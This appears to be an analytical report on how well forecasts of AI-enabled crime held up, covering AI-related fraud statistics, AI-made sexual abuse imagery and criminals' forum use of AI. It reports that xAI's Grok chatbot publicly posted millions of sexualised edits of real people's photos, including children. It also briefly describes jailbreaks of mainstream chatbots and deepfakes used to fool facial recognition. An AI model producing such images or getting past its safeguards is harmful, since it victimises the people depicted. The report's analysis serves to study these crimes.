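The CETaS report of March 2025 covers serious online crime over the next five years and draws on four months of consultation and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement. It found that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage, but that there was widespread evidence of "a substantial acceleration", especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. In Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, lead author Joe Burton says he expects such crime to expand rapidly unless the police get better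 tools. The report's recommendations include an AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency, which would collect data on how criminal groups use AI.

A year later, the National Crime Agency (2026) wrote that reports of fraud had peaked in July and October 2025 but that there was "no evidence of a substantial change in the overall threat". This does not refute CETaS's prediction, because fraudsters may be replacing older methods with AI while the total stays much the same. But it is hard to say what evidence would refute it, since CETaS did not quantify "substantial acceleration", and AI-enabled crime can accelerate a great deal from a low base before anyone notices it in the totals.

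The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared for governments by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images, but that there was little systematic data on how often. This is a problem for every forecast in this field, because nobody can check a predicted rise without a starting figure.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works out at which stages of a crime AI could help, then tests models on those stages and looks for signs of misuse in anonymised records of use. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, by the institute's staff, lists three capabilities that concern them: realistic audio, images and video, planning combined with web search, and agents that can keep a crime going without supervision. The tests can show where an expert panel is wrong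 about the technology, but not whether offenders will bother to use it or be able to collect the money.

### Why vague forecasts are hard to score

Europol's four-yearly assessment of organised crime, *The changing DNA of serious and organised crime* (2025), predicts that AI will make cyber-attacks more sophisticated and scalable, and that they will target data even more than they do today. This is probably true, but almost no outcome could disprove it, because the prediction has no date, starting level or measure of sophistication. Even a fall in the number of attacks would not contradict it if someone judged the remaining ones more sophisticated.

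Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score. For each prediction, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten new crimes an 80 percent chance of becoming common by 2030, and seven do. The score is

(7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.22

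Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The forecaster was right about seven crimes out of ten but scored only slightly better, because the three misses raised the score so much. Saying 70 percent for every crime would have scored 0.21.

Nobody can calculate how accurate the UCL workshop's forecasts were, because the delegates ranked crimes instead of giving probabilities. Three of their top six threats have arguably happened, which is weak evidence of accuracy because a list of 20 crimes is bound to contain some hits and the ranking reflected harm as well as likelihood. Fake reviews were already common when the delegates met, but they ranked low because each campaign does little damage, so their spread does not count against the ranking.

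The workshop's organisers published a reason with each ranking, so readers can see that the delegates were wrong about stalking because of how they thought about scale, and can correct the method without waiting until 2034. Most official forecasts leave out the reasoning, which makes errors much harder to trace.

A warning can also make a forecast look wrong by prompting people to prevent the crime. The UCL delegates thought that barriers and traffic restrictions would stop a driverless vehicle just as they stop one with a driver. If cities install more of them and no attack succeeds, the forecast will look like a false alarm, although it may have helped to prevent an attack. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating what they expect if nobody acts and if a particular defence is in place. CETaS came close to doing so with its warning about police tools, but it did not say how large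 the expansion would be in either case.

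## How much fraud involves AI, and how fast is it growing?

In April 2026, the FBI published its complaint data for 2025 with an AI category for the first time, providing a starting figure for AI-related fraud. Its complaint centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2.2 percent of the 1,008,597 it received and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. The FBI did not record the category in earlier years, so a growth rate cannot yet be calculated from its data.

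### Where the AI losses are

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-related losses. It is also the costliest type of fraud overall, but with a smaller share, 41 percent of all losses. Fraudsters advertise investments with fake videos of celebrities or chief executives, then use chat software to hold thousands of differently worded conversations with people who respond.

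| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
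| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The FBI's breakdown is incomplete. Its categories, including some that are not fraud, add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so some of the shares in the table are probably too low. The FBI also gives two different totals for AI complaints that involve cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. It may have compiled the breakdown from only some of the complaints.

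The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap exists because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than other frauds, makes up a larger share of the AI complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for complaints involving AI and $118,500 overall.

Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble get a great deal of publicity, but the FBI reports just over $5 million in losses to these "distress" scams, less than 1 percent of the AI total. Some families may be too embarrassed to report them, but so may victims of romance fraud. In employment fraud, the victim can be the employer. Impostors use altered voices, and possibly deepfakes, in online job interviews, usually to get into a company's computer network. Interviewers have noticed lip movements and coughs that do not match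 the sound.

People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI complaints and suffered 39 percent of the losses. Their share of losses to all internet crime is almost the same, 37 percent, so AI fraud does not seem to hit older people unusually hard.

### What makes a complaint "AI-related"

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This very loose test covers victims of fake AI trading robots, even if the swindler used no AI. Read literally, it also covers someone who mentions asking a chatbot whether an email was genuine. Other victims may assume that a convincing voice was a clone.

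The count also misses frauds where the victim never noticed the AI, so it partly measures how visible AI is to victims. Experts think phishing is one of the crimes in which AI has spread fastest, yet victims mention AI in only 0.4 percent of phishing complaints, against 6 percent of investment fraud complaints. This is probably because an AI-written email looks like one written by a person, while victims may later learn from a warning or news story that a celebrity video was fake.

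The FBI argues that many victims do not realise AI was involved, and cites the gap between the $632 million of AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. This is plausible, but the gap is not evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The two errors can be put into one sum. Let g be the fraction of AI-related complaints in which the offender really used AI, and n the fraction of victims of AI fraud who notice the AI and mention it. If victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims, then

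true share = reported share × g ÷ n

If 80 percent of the mentions of AI are right and one in five victims of AI fraud notices the AI, the true share of complaints involving AI is 2.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or about 9 percent. If half the mentions are right and half the victims notice, it is 2.2 percent, the same as the reported share. Nobody has measured either rate, so estimates of 2 percent and 10 percent are both defensible.

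### Interpol's 55 percent

INTERPOL (2026) announced on 3 August 2026 that AI was enabling 55 percent of reported cybercrimes across Africa, about 25 times the American share. If AI were involved in 55 percent of American cases too, victims would have to be missing it in 24 of every 25 cases that involved it, even if every mention of AI were right.

The 55 percent figure comes from a survey that authorities in 36 countries answered for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). It is almost certainly the share of countries whose authorities see AI in cases at least occasionally, although INTERPOL has described it as a share of crimes. It combines the 47 percent who answered "occasionally" and the 8 percent who answered "frequently". The other options were "rarely", "never" and "not sure". A single crime cannot involve AI occasionally, so respondents were presumably describing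 how often they saw AI in their country's cases. The percentages also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47 percent and 3 of 36 is 8 percent.

The two figures are compatible because INTERPOL's is a share of countries and the FBI's is a share of complaints. With AI in 2.2 percent of its complaints, the FBI could fairly have answered "occasionally" to INTERPOL's question, and the United States would then have counted in full towards INTERPOL's percentage. INTERPOL's survey also covers all cybercrime, including ransomware, and relies on officials' impressions. In the same survey, only 8 percent of intelligence analysts had advanced AI expertise.

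INTERPOL reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. But a police operation in 2025 broke up one Zambia-based network that had taken $300 million from 60,000 people. If the totals for 2025 include that network, both losses and the number of victims fell across all other cases.

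### British reports and Chinese cases

Britain has one of the few official counts of AI-related fraud that cover more than one year. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 the year before, according to the first annual assessment from Report Fraud, the national reporting service (City of London Police, 2026). Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest category and usually involved a fake video of a public figure.

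The fivefold rise in one year started from a tiny base. Report Fraud (2026) puts total fraud losses at £2.6 billion in 2024/25, so AI-related losses were about 0.05 percent of the total. The American share for 2025 was about 90 times higher. Fraudsters advertise on the same social networks in both countries, so their use of AI is unlikely to differ that much. The British test is stricter because the victim has to name AI as a factor, which probably explains part of the difference.

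Changes in reporting may also account for some of the British growth. Report Fraud replaced the old reporting service, Action Fraud, in December 2025, partway through the second year. By then victims had read more about deepfakes, which makes them more likely to suspect one.

China publishes a lot about fraud but little about AI's part in it. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) quotes a senior police official who listed deception, identity theft and break-ins among the uses of AI. The only count it gives is of online rumour cases, more than 170 in the first half of 2026.

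Measuring AI fraud also requires deciding what to count. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces, which fraudsters used to get past facial recognition and open accounts. AI fraud would look rare if this were counted as one case and very common if it were counted as 50,000 forgeries. The later scams could be counted instead, but their number is unknown.

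### What 167 documented cases add

Researchers who want a longer history have to collect cases themselves. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), an article in a Taylor & Francis journal, analyses 167 documented frauds worldwide between 2019 and 2025 that used AI or deepfakes. It finds that cases increased sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became publicly available. The victims were mostly companies at first and increasingly individuals later, and losses shifted the same way after a delay.

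The shift towards individuals is probably real, because the fraud in the American and British data also consists largely of fake investments sold to the public. The UCL delegates' expectation about individual victims was therefore more accurate than the early cases suggested.

The trend in the number of cases is less reliable. A collection of 167 cases over seven years is less than 1 percent of the complaints the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 alone, so it can show what such frauds look like but not how common they are. Any collection of documented cases also grows when journalists become more interested. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 64 deepfake incidents of all kinds from 2017 to 2023, 150 in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025, but included only incidents that the media had covered. The roughly eightfold rise in the monthly rate within a year probably reflects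 both a real increase and a good deal of extra media coverage.

The article also finds evidence that targeted regulation reduced exposure to AI fraud in China, but it compares countries whose press and police publish very different amounts of information about fraud.

### The Arup video call

The best-known case of AI fraud against a company happened in early 2024. A finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a "secret transaction". According to TrustWord's *Scam Directory*, the worker suspected phishing. The worker stopped doubting after joining a video call and seeing the finance chief and several familiar colleagues speak and move naturally.

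According to AB magazine, a worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had used publicly available footage of the real employees, and that the figures on the screen mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the worker. The worker discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

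Most of this scheme followed the fake-executive version of business email compromise, which began in 2013, and AI changed only one step. The worker's suspicion of the email would probably have ended the fraud, but the fake video call overcame it. Until then, seeing several colleagues on a screen had been a sensible way to check a strange request. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have worked as well in 2024 as in 2013, because it does not depend on spotting a fake.

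Arup's loss was too large to be typical. In 2025 the FBI recorded $30.3 million in AI-related losses from business email compromise, across 135 complaints. A single fraud the size of Arup's would have raised that total by more than 80 percent, so a jump in companies' AI-related losses from one year to the next is weak evidence of a trend.

### New frauds or cheaper old ones?

Nearly all of these cases are old frauds made more convincing with AI. The City of London Police describe AI as supporting "existing fraud types", and every AI-related loss in the American breakdown fits a category that existed before generative AI. The faked video meeting probably does count as a lasting new method, though, because other offenders have since used deepfake video to obtain bank transfers.

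The strongest candidates for a new type of fraud are those that deceive a machine. The Qingdao videos were made to fool facial recognition software, and British victims have told police they believe criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks. Forgers have always imitated customers, but voiceprints and face scans became targets only when banks and apps started to rely on them. If this kind of fraud spreads, it will give fraudsters more accounts to receive money, including money from frauds that involve no fake celebrity or relative.

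The evidence that AI has made fraud cheaper is indirect. In Britain, payment fraud cases rose by 11 percent in 2025 (Tennant, *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, 2026), but losses rose by only 4 percent, to £1.28 billion (Verafin, *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion*, 2026). The average loss per case therefore fell by about 6 percent. Cheaper attempts should lower the average loss, as in the break-even example, but so would faster blocking by banks.

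### Has total fraud risen faster than before?

American fraud losses did not start growing faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as we would expect if AI were already transforming fraud. The FBI's totals cover all internet crime, about 85 percent of which by value is fraud. They grew about 31 percent a year from 2015 to 2020, from $1.1 billion to $4.2 billion. They then grew 57 percent a year to reach $10.3 billion in 2022, and 27 percent a year to reach $20.9 billion in 2025.

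Losses in 2025 were about 30 percent above the roughly $16 billion that the 2015–2020 trend would have reached. But that gap opened during the pandemic and was wider in 2022, at 44 percent. The yearly increase in losses has grown slightly, from about $3.1 billion before the end of 2022 to $3.5 billion after it. These sums are not adjusted for inflation.

AI may still have added to the total, because growth might have slowed further without it. Complaints rose by 17 percent in 2025, from 859,532 in 2024 (Security Boulevard, *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List*, 2026), and losses rose by 26 percent. Even if all $893 million of AI-related losses were new in 2025 and would not have occurred without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of that year's increase in losses. Frauds whose victims did not notice the AI could raise that share by an unknown amount.

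Fraud totals in Britain are rising moderately. In an assessment for the government's fraud strategy, the National Assessment Centre (2026) judges it likely that the threat increased between 2023 and 2025. Cases in the industry's National Fraud Database reached a record 444,000 in 2025, only 6 percent more than in 2024 (Sims, *Fraud cases hit record high as criminals adapt and scale*). The payment fraud figures imply that growth in cases slowed from about 18 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. A longer comparison is difficult because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has comparable data on authorised fraud, where victims make the payment themselves, only from 2020.

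The best hint of an AI effect is in British investment fraud. Losses to investment scams rose by 40 percent in 2025, according to Tennant, far more than losses to payment fraud as a whole, and victims mention AI most often in investment fraud. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) reports losses of £879.8 million for the year and a 31 percent rise in reports, though police say more fraud is not the only reason for the increase. All the losses that British victims linked to AI come to £9.6 million, equal to about 1 percent of the investment fraud losses. Either victims miss nearly all the AI used against them, or something else, such as the growing use of cryptocurrency, is causing most of the rise.

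Fraud in China has been falling, even though fraudsters there had AI tools throughout. Police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, according to The Star's *China records 12.8% drip in criminal cases* (2026). *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (Wang, 2025) puts the total solved from 2021 to mid-2025 at about 1.74 million, or nearly 390,000 a year. The number of solved cases depends on police work as much as on crime, but *Telecom and online fraud cases fall for eight consecutive months* (Yang, 2026) reports that the number of cases was lower than a year earlier in every month from October 2025. A police official credited tighter regulation and public education, among other measures, and China has worked with Myanmar and Cambodia to clear out large scam compounds.

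## Why did AI-made sexual images spread so quickly?

American fraud losses did not start growing faster after generative AI arrived, but AI-made sexual images went from rare to common in about three years. The category covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Legislators in several countries have since created new offences, so a forecaster can date both the spread of the crime and the legal response.

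### From 4,700 reports to 400,000

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from internet companies and the public. In January 2023, it began tracking reports that involve generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and more than 400,000 for 2025, an 85-fold rise in two years.

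The cases in these reports are unconfirmed. American companies must report suspected abuse material once they know about it, and they often have little other information.

| What the 2025 reports described | Number (at least) |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | 200,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using AI on an existing abuse file | 145,000 |
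| Users trying to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |

About half of the reports therefore don't make clear how AI was involved. The training-data reports come from companies that screen the images they collect to train models. These companies may find an old photograph of abuse that someone posted online, in which case nobody used AI to commit a crime.

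Screening can account for most of the reports in a year. NCMEC at first put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, of which Amazon's AI business had submitted 1.1 million after screening training data. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that Amazon's reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. The figure of 400,000 is roughly the total without them. An earlier NCMEC release, *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), counted 440,419 reports in the first half of 2025 alone, so it probably included some of the reports that NCMEC later left out.

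The number of 2025 reports is therefore 1.5 million, 400,000, 182,000 (those that describe an offender) or 7,000 (those that describe somebody generating or possessing the material), depending on the definition. The 2023 figure is also uncertain, because the report form had no checkbox for AI until October of that year. The growth is probably real, but "85-fold" is not a reliable measure of how much the crime grew.

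### Other counts of the same crime

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, look at each image and decide whether it is criminal. Its counts are therefore closer to confirmed cases, but those counts grew at very different rates.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC reports linked to AI | 67,000 in 2024 | 400,000 in 2025 | 6-fold |
| IWF reports containing AI-made abuse images | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | 2.5-fold |
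| AI-made videos the IWF assessed as criminal | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 265-fold |
| All AI-made images and videos the IWF assessed as criminal | about 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | 14% |
| British children reporting faked images of themselves | 397 in 2025 | 420 in half of 2026 | about 2-fold at a yearly rate |

The counts of reports and videos come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 14 percent rise comes from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Together they imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to the 4,512 that Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, since nearly all of the 2024 material was stills. The IWF's analysts think offenders may have moved to video when several open-weight video models appeared in 2025. They also warn that their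 totals depend on where they choose to look.

The IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, which *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026) describes as 40 percent more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be almost three times the 2025 total but only about 80 percent above the 2024 total. Because 2025 was a low year, a forecaster who starts from it will greatly overestimate growth.

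The last row of the table comes from Report Remove, a service that lets British children ask to have sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the 420 images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The series is still one of the more useful ones, because it counts victims and companies' reporting policies can't inflate it.

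Surveys reach victims who never report anything. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2 percent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8 percent admitted to offending. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, reported in 2025 that about one in 17 of the teenagers it surveyed had been the subject of a fake nude. If that rate held for all of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, there would be about 1.2 million victims. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 5,700 reports directly from victims of all kinds of sexual exploitation. Thorn's survey was small, but its rate would have to be more than 200 times too high for the number of victims to match the number of reports.

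Most of the world lacks the data to make a comparison. The research institute Childlight examined 103 countries and areas and found representative surveys covering both offline and online abuse in only 22, according to Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026).

### What the offender no longer needs

A forecaster who checked this crime against the six steps that decide whether a fraud can grow would find very few obstacles. The need for skill was the first to disappear. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes single applications that now do what used to take several tools and some expertise. Members of the public have also reached illegal services by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

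Unlike a gang that automates scam calls, somebody who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no money to move. They want the picture itself or want to humiliate the person in it, so they succeed as soon as the picture exists or circulates. Only the businesses that sell "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, have to collect payments. Card companies and app stores can put pressure on those businesses, but not on somebody running a free model at home.

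AI can make a sexual image from an ordinary photograph, so almost anyone can become a target. Before, an offender who wanted a sexual image of a particular child had to abuse the child, deceive the child into sending one, or get it from somebody who had. Girls made up 97 percent of the subjects in the illegal AI images the IWF assessed in 2025.

The same change helps blackmailers. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made a fake one to threaten the child with. Reports of financial sextortion, in which the offender demands money to keep a sexual image private, averaged 137 a day in 2025, up 37 percent. NCMEC does not say how many involved AI. Participants in the 2019 UCL workshop had imagined software that searched for a victim's secrets, but making a fake image turned out to be easier.

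Few people were in a position to notice or stop the offenders. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was somebody in the child's life. Teachers cannot see what a pupil does with a class photograph at home, and they usually learn of it when the image is already spreading through the school. Companies noticed little more than teachers did: NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 of the files they received from 2023 to 2025 as AI-made, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000.

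AI-made sexual images involve many offenders with a few victims each, the same pattern that led the UCL delegates to rank AI-assisted stalking near the bottom. The threat of punishment could help prevent these offences, because it matters most when an offence is easy to commit, and the police can find a classmate or relative far more easily than a swindler abroad. But many of these offenders are children, whom courts are reluctant to punish.

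### What happened when Grok removed the last barrier

Until the end of 2025, offenders had to find a tool for making these images. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to its chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The editing feature was apparently already available, so the fourteenfold jump seems to have come more from publicity than from any new capability.

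Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images and put the figure at 65 percent, or about three million. Its wider definition included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the three million are jokes of the kind Musk had posted of himself.

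The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,000 over eleven days. Because the estimate rests on so few images, the true number could easily be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000, so "at least" 23,000, as Vergnolle (2026) puts it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, is too definite. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2 percent of the images in another sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes non-sexual images.

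Even by the lower estimate, Grok's users produced about 43,000 sexualised images every five hours. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual images of real people, held that many videos at its peak in 2023, though a still picture takes less work than a video. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said earlier nudifying tools had never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

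X then restricted the feature, and the number of images fell sharply. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and a week later it said nobody could use Grok's account to put real people into bikinis. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) found explicit material in June. A single company started the surge and ended most of it within three weeks. It is unusual for one company to have that much control, and none will have it over open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

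### How long the law took

Some laws covered fake sexual images of children decades before AI-made ones spread. In 1994, Britain extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that merely look like photographs. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on purely virtual child pornography in 2002, and Congress replaced it the next year with a ban on obscene material of that kind. The gap in the law concerned sexual images of adults and the tools used to make such images.

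Sexual deepfakes of adults became widely known at the end of 2017. The delays below are counted from then, except in the last row, where the delay is counted from spring 2023, when the IWF first saw AI-made abuse images.

| Law | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: sharing sexual deepfakes | July 2019 | 1½ years |
| South Korea: making or distributing them | June 2020 | 2½ years |
| England and Wales: sharing them | January 2024 | 6 years |
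| Australia: sharing them | September 2024 | nearly 7 years |
| United States: publishing them (Take It Down Act) | May 2025 | 7½ years |
| England and Wales: making them | passed June 2025, in force early 2026 | 7½ years to passage |
| European Union: ban on nudification tools | December 2026 | 9 years |
| United Kingdom: AI tools for making child abuse material | bill in February 2025, law by October 2026 | under 2 years to the bill, up to 3½ to the law |

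The first offence was created quickly, but most countries took six years or more. Britain created its offence on AI tools faster than that, probably because hardly anyone would defend such tools and Parliament already had a crime bill to put it in. The offence carries up to five years in prison. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began monitoring AI only in early 2023, so the first images may be older than its first sighting, and the delay before the British offence may have been longer than it appears.

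The British government announced a ban on nudification apps in December 2025, just before the Grok affair. The affair then pushed ministers to bring the offence of making a sexual deepfake into force within weeks, more than half a year after it had passed into law. A forecaster who relies on the date a law passed can therefore be wrong by months about when it takes effect. According to the IWF, AI-made abuse images of children are still not illegal in every EU country, and a directive that would change this has not passed.

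### Prosecutions and platform duties

Early prosecutions mostly relied on older offences. In October 2024 an English court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included making abuse images from ordinary photographs of real children that customers sent him. In the United States, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, under a 2003 obscenity law. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, because the constitution protects the possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges stand. Some defendants now also claim that genuine evidence of abuse is an AI fake.

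Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required American platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. In 2025, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove abusive images of children after NCMEC notified them, so the law requires somewhat faster removal than companies were achieving for the worst material.

Regulators have moved slowly on the largest case. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an inquiry into X on 12 January 2026, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the inquiry as open in October. The law requires Ofcom to issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before making a final one. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* also describes a gap in British law, which does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web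 and cannot produce pornography. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or only needs to enforce the ones it has. The Grok case supports the second answer for platforms, since X already had duties to assess and reduce such risks.

The American states of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November 2026. They allege that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Wired* story. The summary also mentions a complaint that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the CyberTipline were incomplete. NCMEC had named xAI among the companies whose reports often lacked enough information to locate the offence, but it says xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

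### What could a forecaster have seen in 2019?

Nearly all the conditions for the spread of AI-made sexual images were visible in 2019. In June an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that made a fake nude from one photograph of a woman. So many people tried to get it that the programmer withdrew it within days, saying that the world was not ready. Virginia's law on such images took effect the following week. That autumn Deeptrace, a company in Amsterdam, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2018. It found that 96 percent were pornographic and that the people in these were all women.

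DeepNude was a better signal than the 14,678 videos. The videos showed mainly celebrities, partly because face-swapping then required many pictures of the victim and some patience. DeepNude showed that one picture was enough and that many people wanted to use the app. The only remaining obstacles were poor image quality and the difficulty of getting the software, and both were likely to diminish.

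The timing was much harder to predict. Reports took off in 2023 and 2024, after image generators that anybody could download appeared in 2022, and hardly anyone in 2019 was predicting those. It was also hard to foresee that a large social network would build such a tool into its own service. In 2019 it was safer to assume that mainstream companies would act against such tools, as they mostly had with DeepNude, when GitHub removed copies of the code.

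## Are hackers and extortionists adopting AI as fast as predicted?

Extorting an organisation takes more steps than making a fake nude, which needs only a photograph and an app. A hacker has to break in, find data worth stealing, copy it, threaten the victim and collect a payment. AI has to help with several of these steps before it changes the crime much, and forecasters expected AI to do so. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues predicted more effective attacks within about five years, and in 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol imagined ransomware that chooses its own targets and spreads by itself.

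The evidence since then seems to conflict. Researchers who read criminals' forums found little change up to the end of 2025, while AI companies describe customers who let AI run most of an attack.

### What 97,895 forum threads contained

The forum evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which Hughes, Collier and Thomas published in March 2026. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Not all of these were about AI, because the search words also included "model", which has many other uses.

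Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from topics that software had sorted. An open-weight AI model, instructed to find discussions of coding and hacking with AI, picked the other 2,603. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The threads the AI model picked were longer and more detailed than the rest, and they made coding with AI look far more important than it was. In the other 600 threads, members used AI for other things much more often than for coding. Anyone who had collected only the striking examples would have concluded that AI was transforming hacking.

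### Criminal chatbots that disappointed

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. WormGPT was the best known. The press covered these products heavily, and forum members kept asking for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone using them successfully. The chatbots would discuss crime in general terms, but users said the tools could not produce working code without expert guidance. The self-described developers of one much-publicised product closed it and admitted that it was just a freely available language model without restrictions.

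Interest then moved to jailbreaks, tricks that make a mainstream chatbot ignore its restrictions. After late 2024, members complained that these were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that its safeguards work. A determined offender can get past them, but the added expense and trouble make large-scale misuse harder.

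Beginners gained the least from AI. They can already copy a ready-made script or rent an attack for a few pounds, so a chatbot that helps them write a worse script is of little use. Beginners also join forums for company and status. Members who could already program did find AI useful, mostly in their day jobs and hobby projects, where it saved them from looking up error messages online. They warned that someone who cannot read code will not know which part has broken.

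### Where AI did catch on

AI was most popular for schemes that earn very little each time and so need volume. Members filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, ran large numbers of fake social media accounts and sold hastily made e-books. They also used AI to write messages, clone voices and get past identity checks in romance fraud and when selling sexual chat under a false identity. According to the University of Strathclyde, where Thomas works, the successes were in hiding patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots for harassment and fraud.

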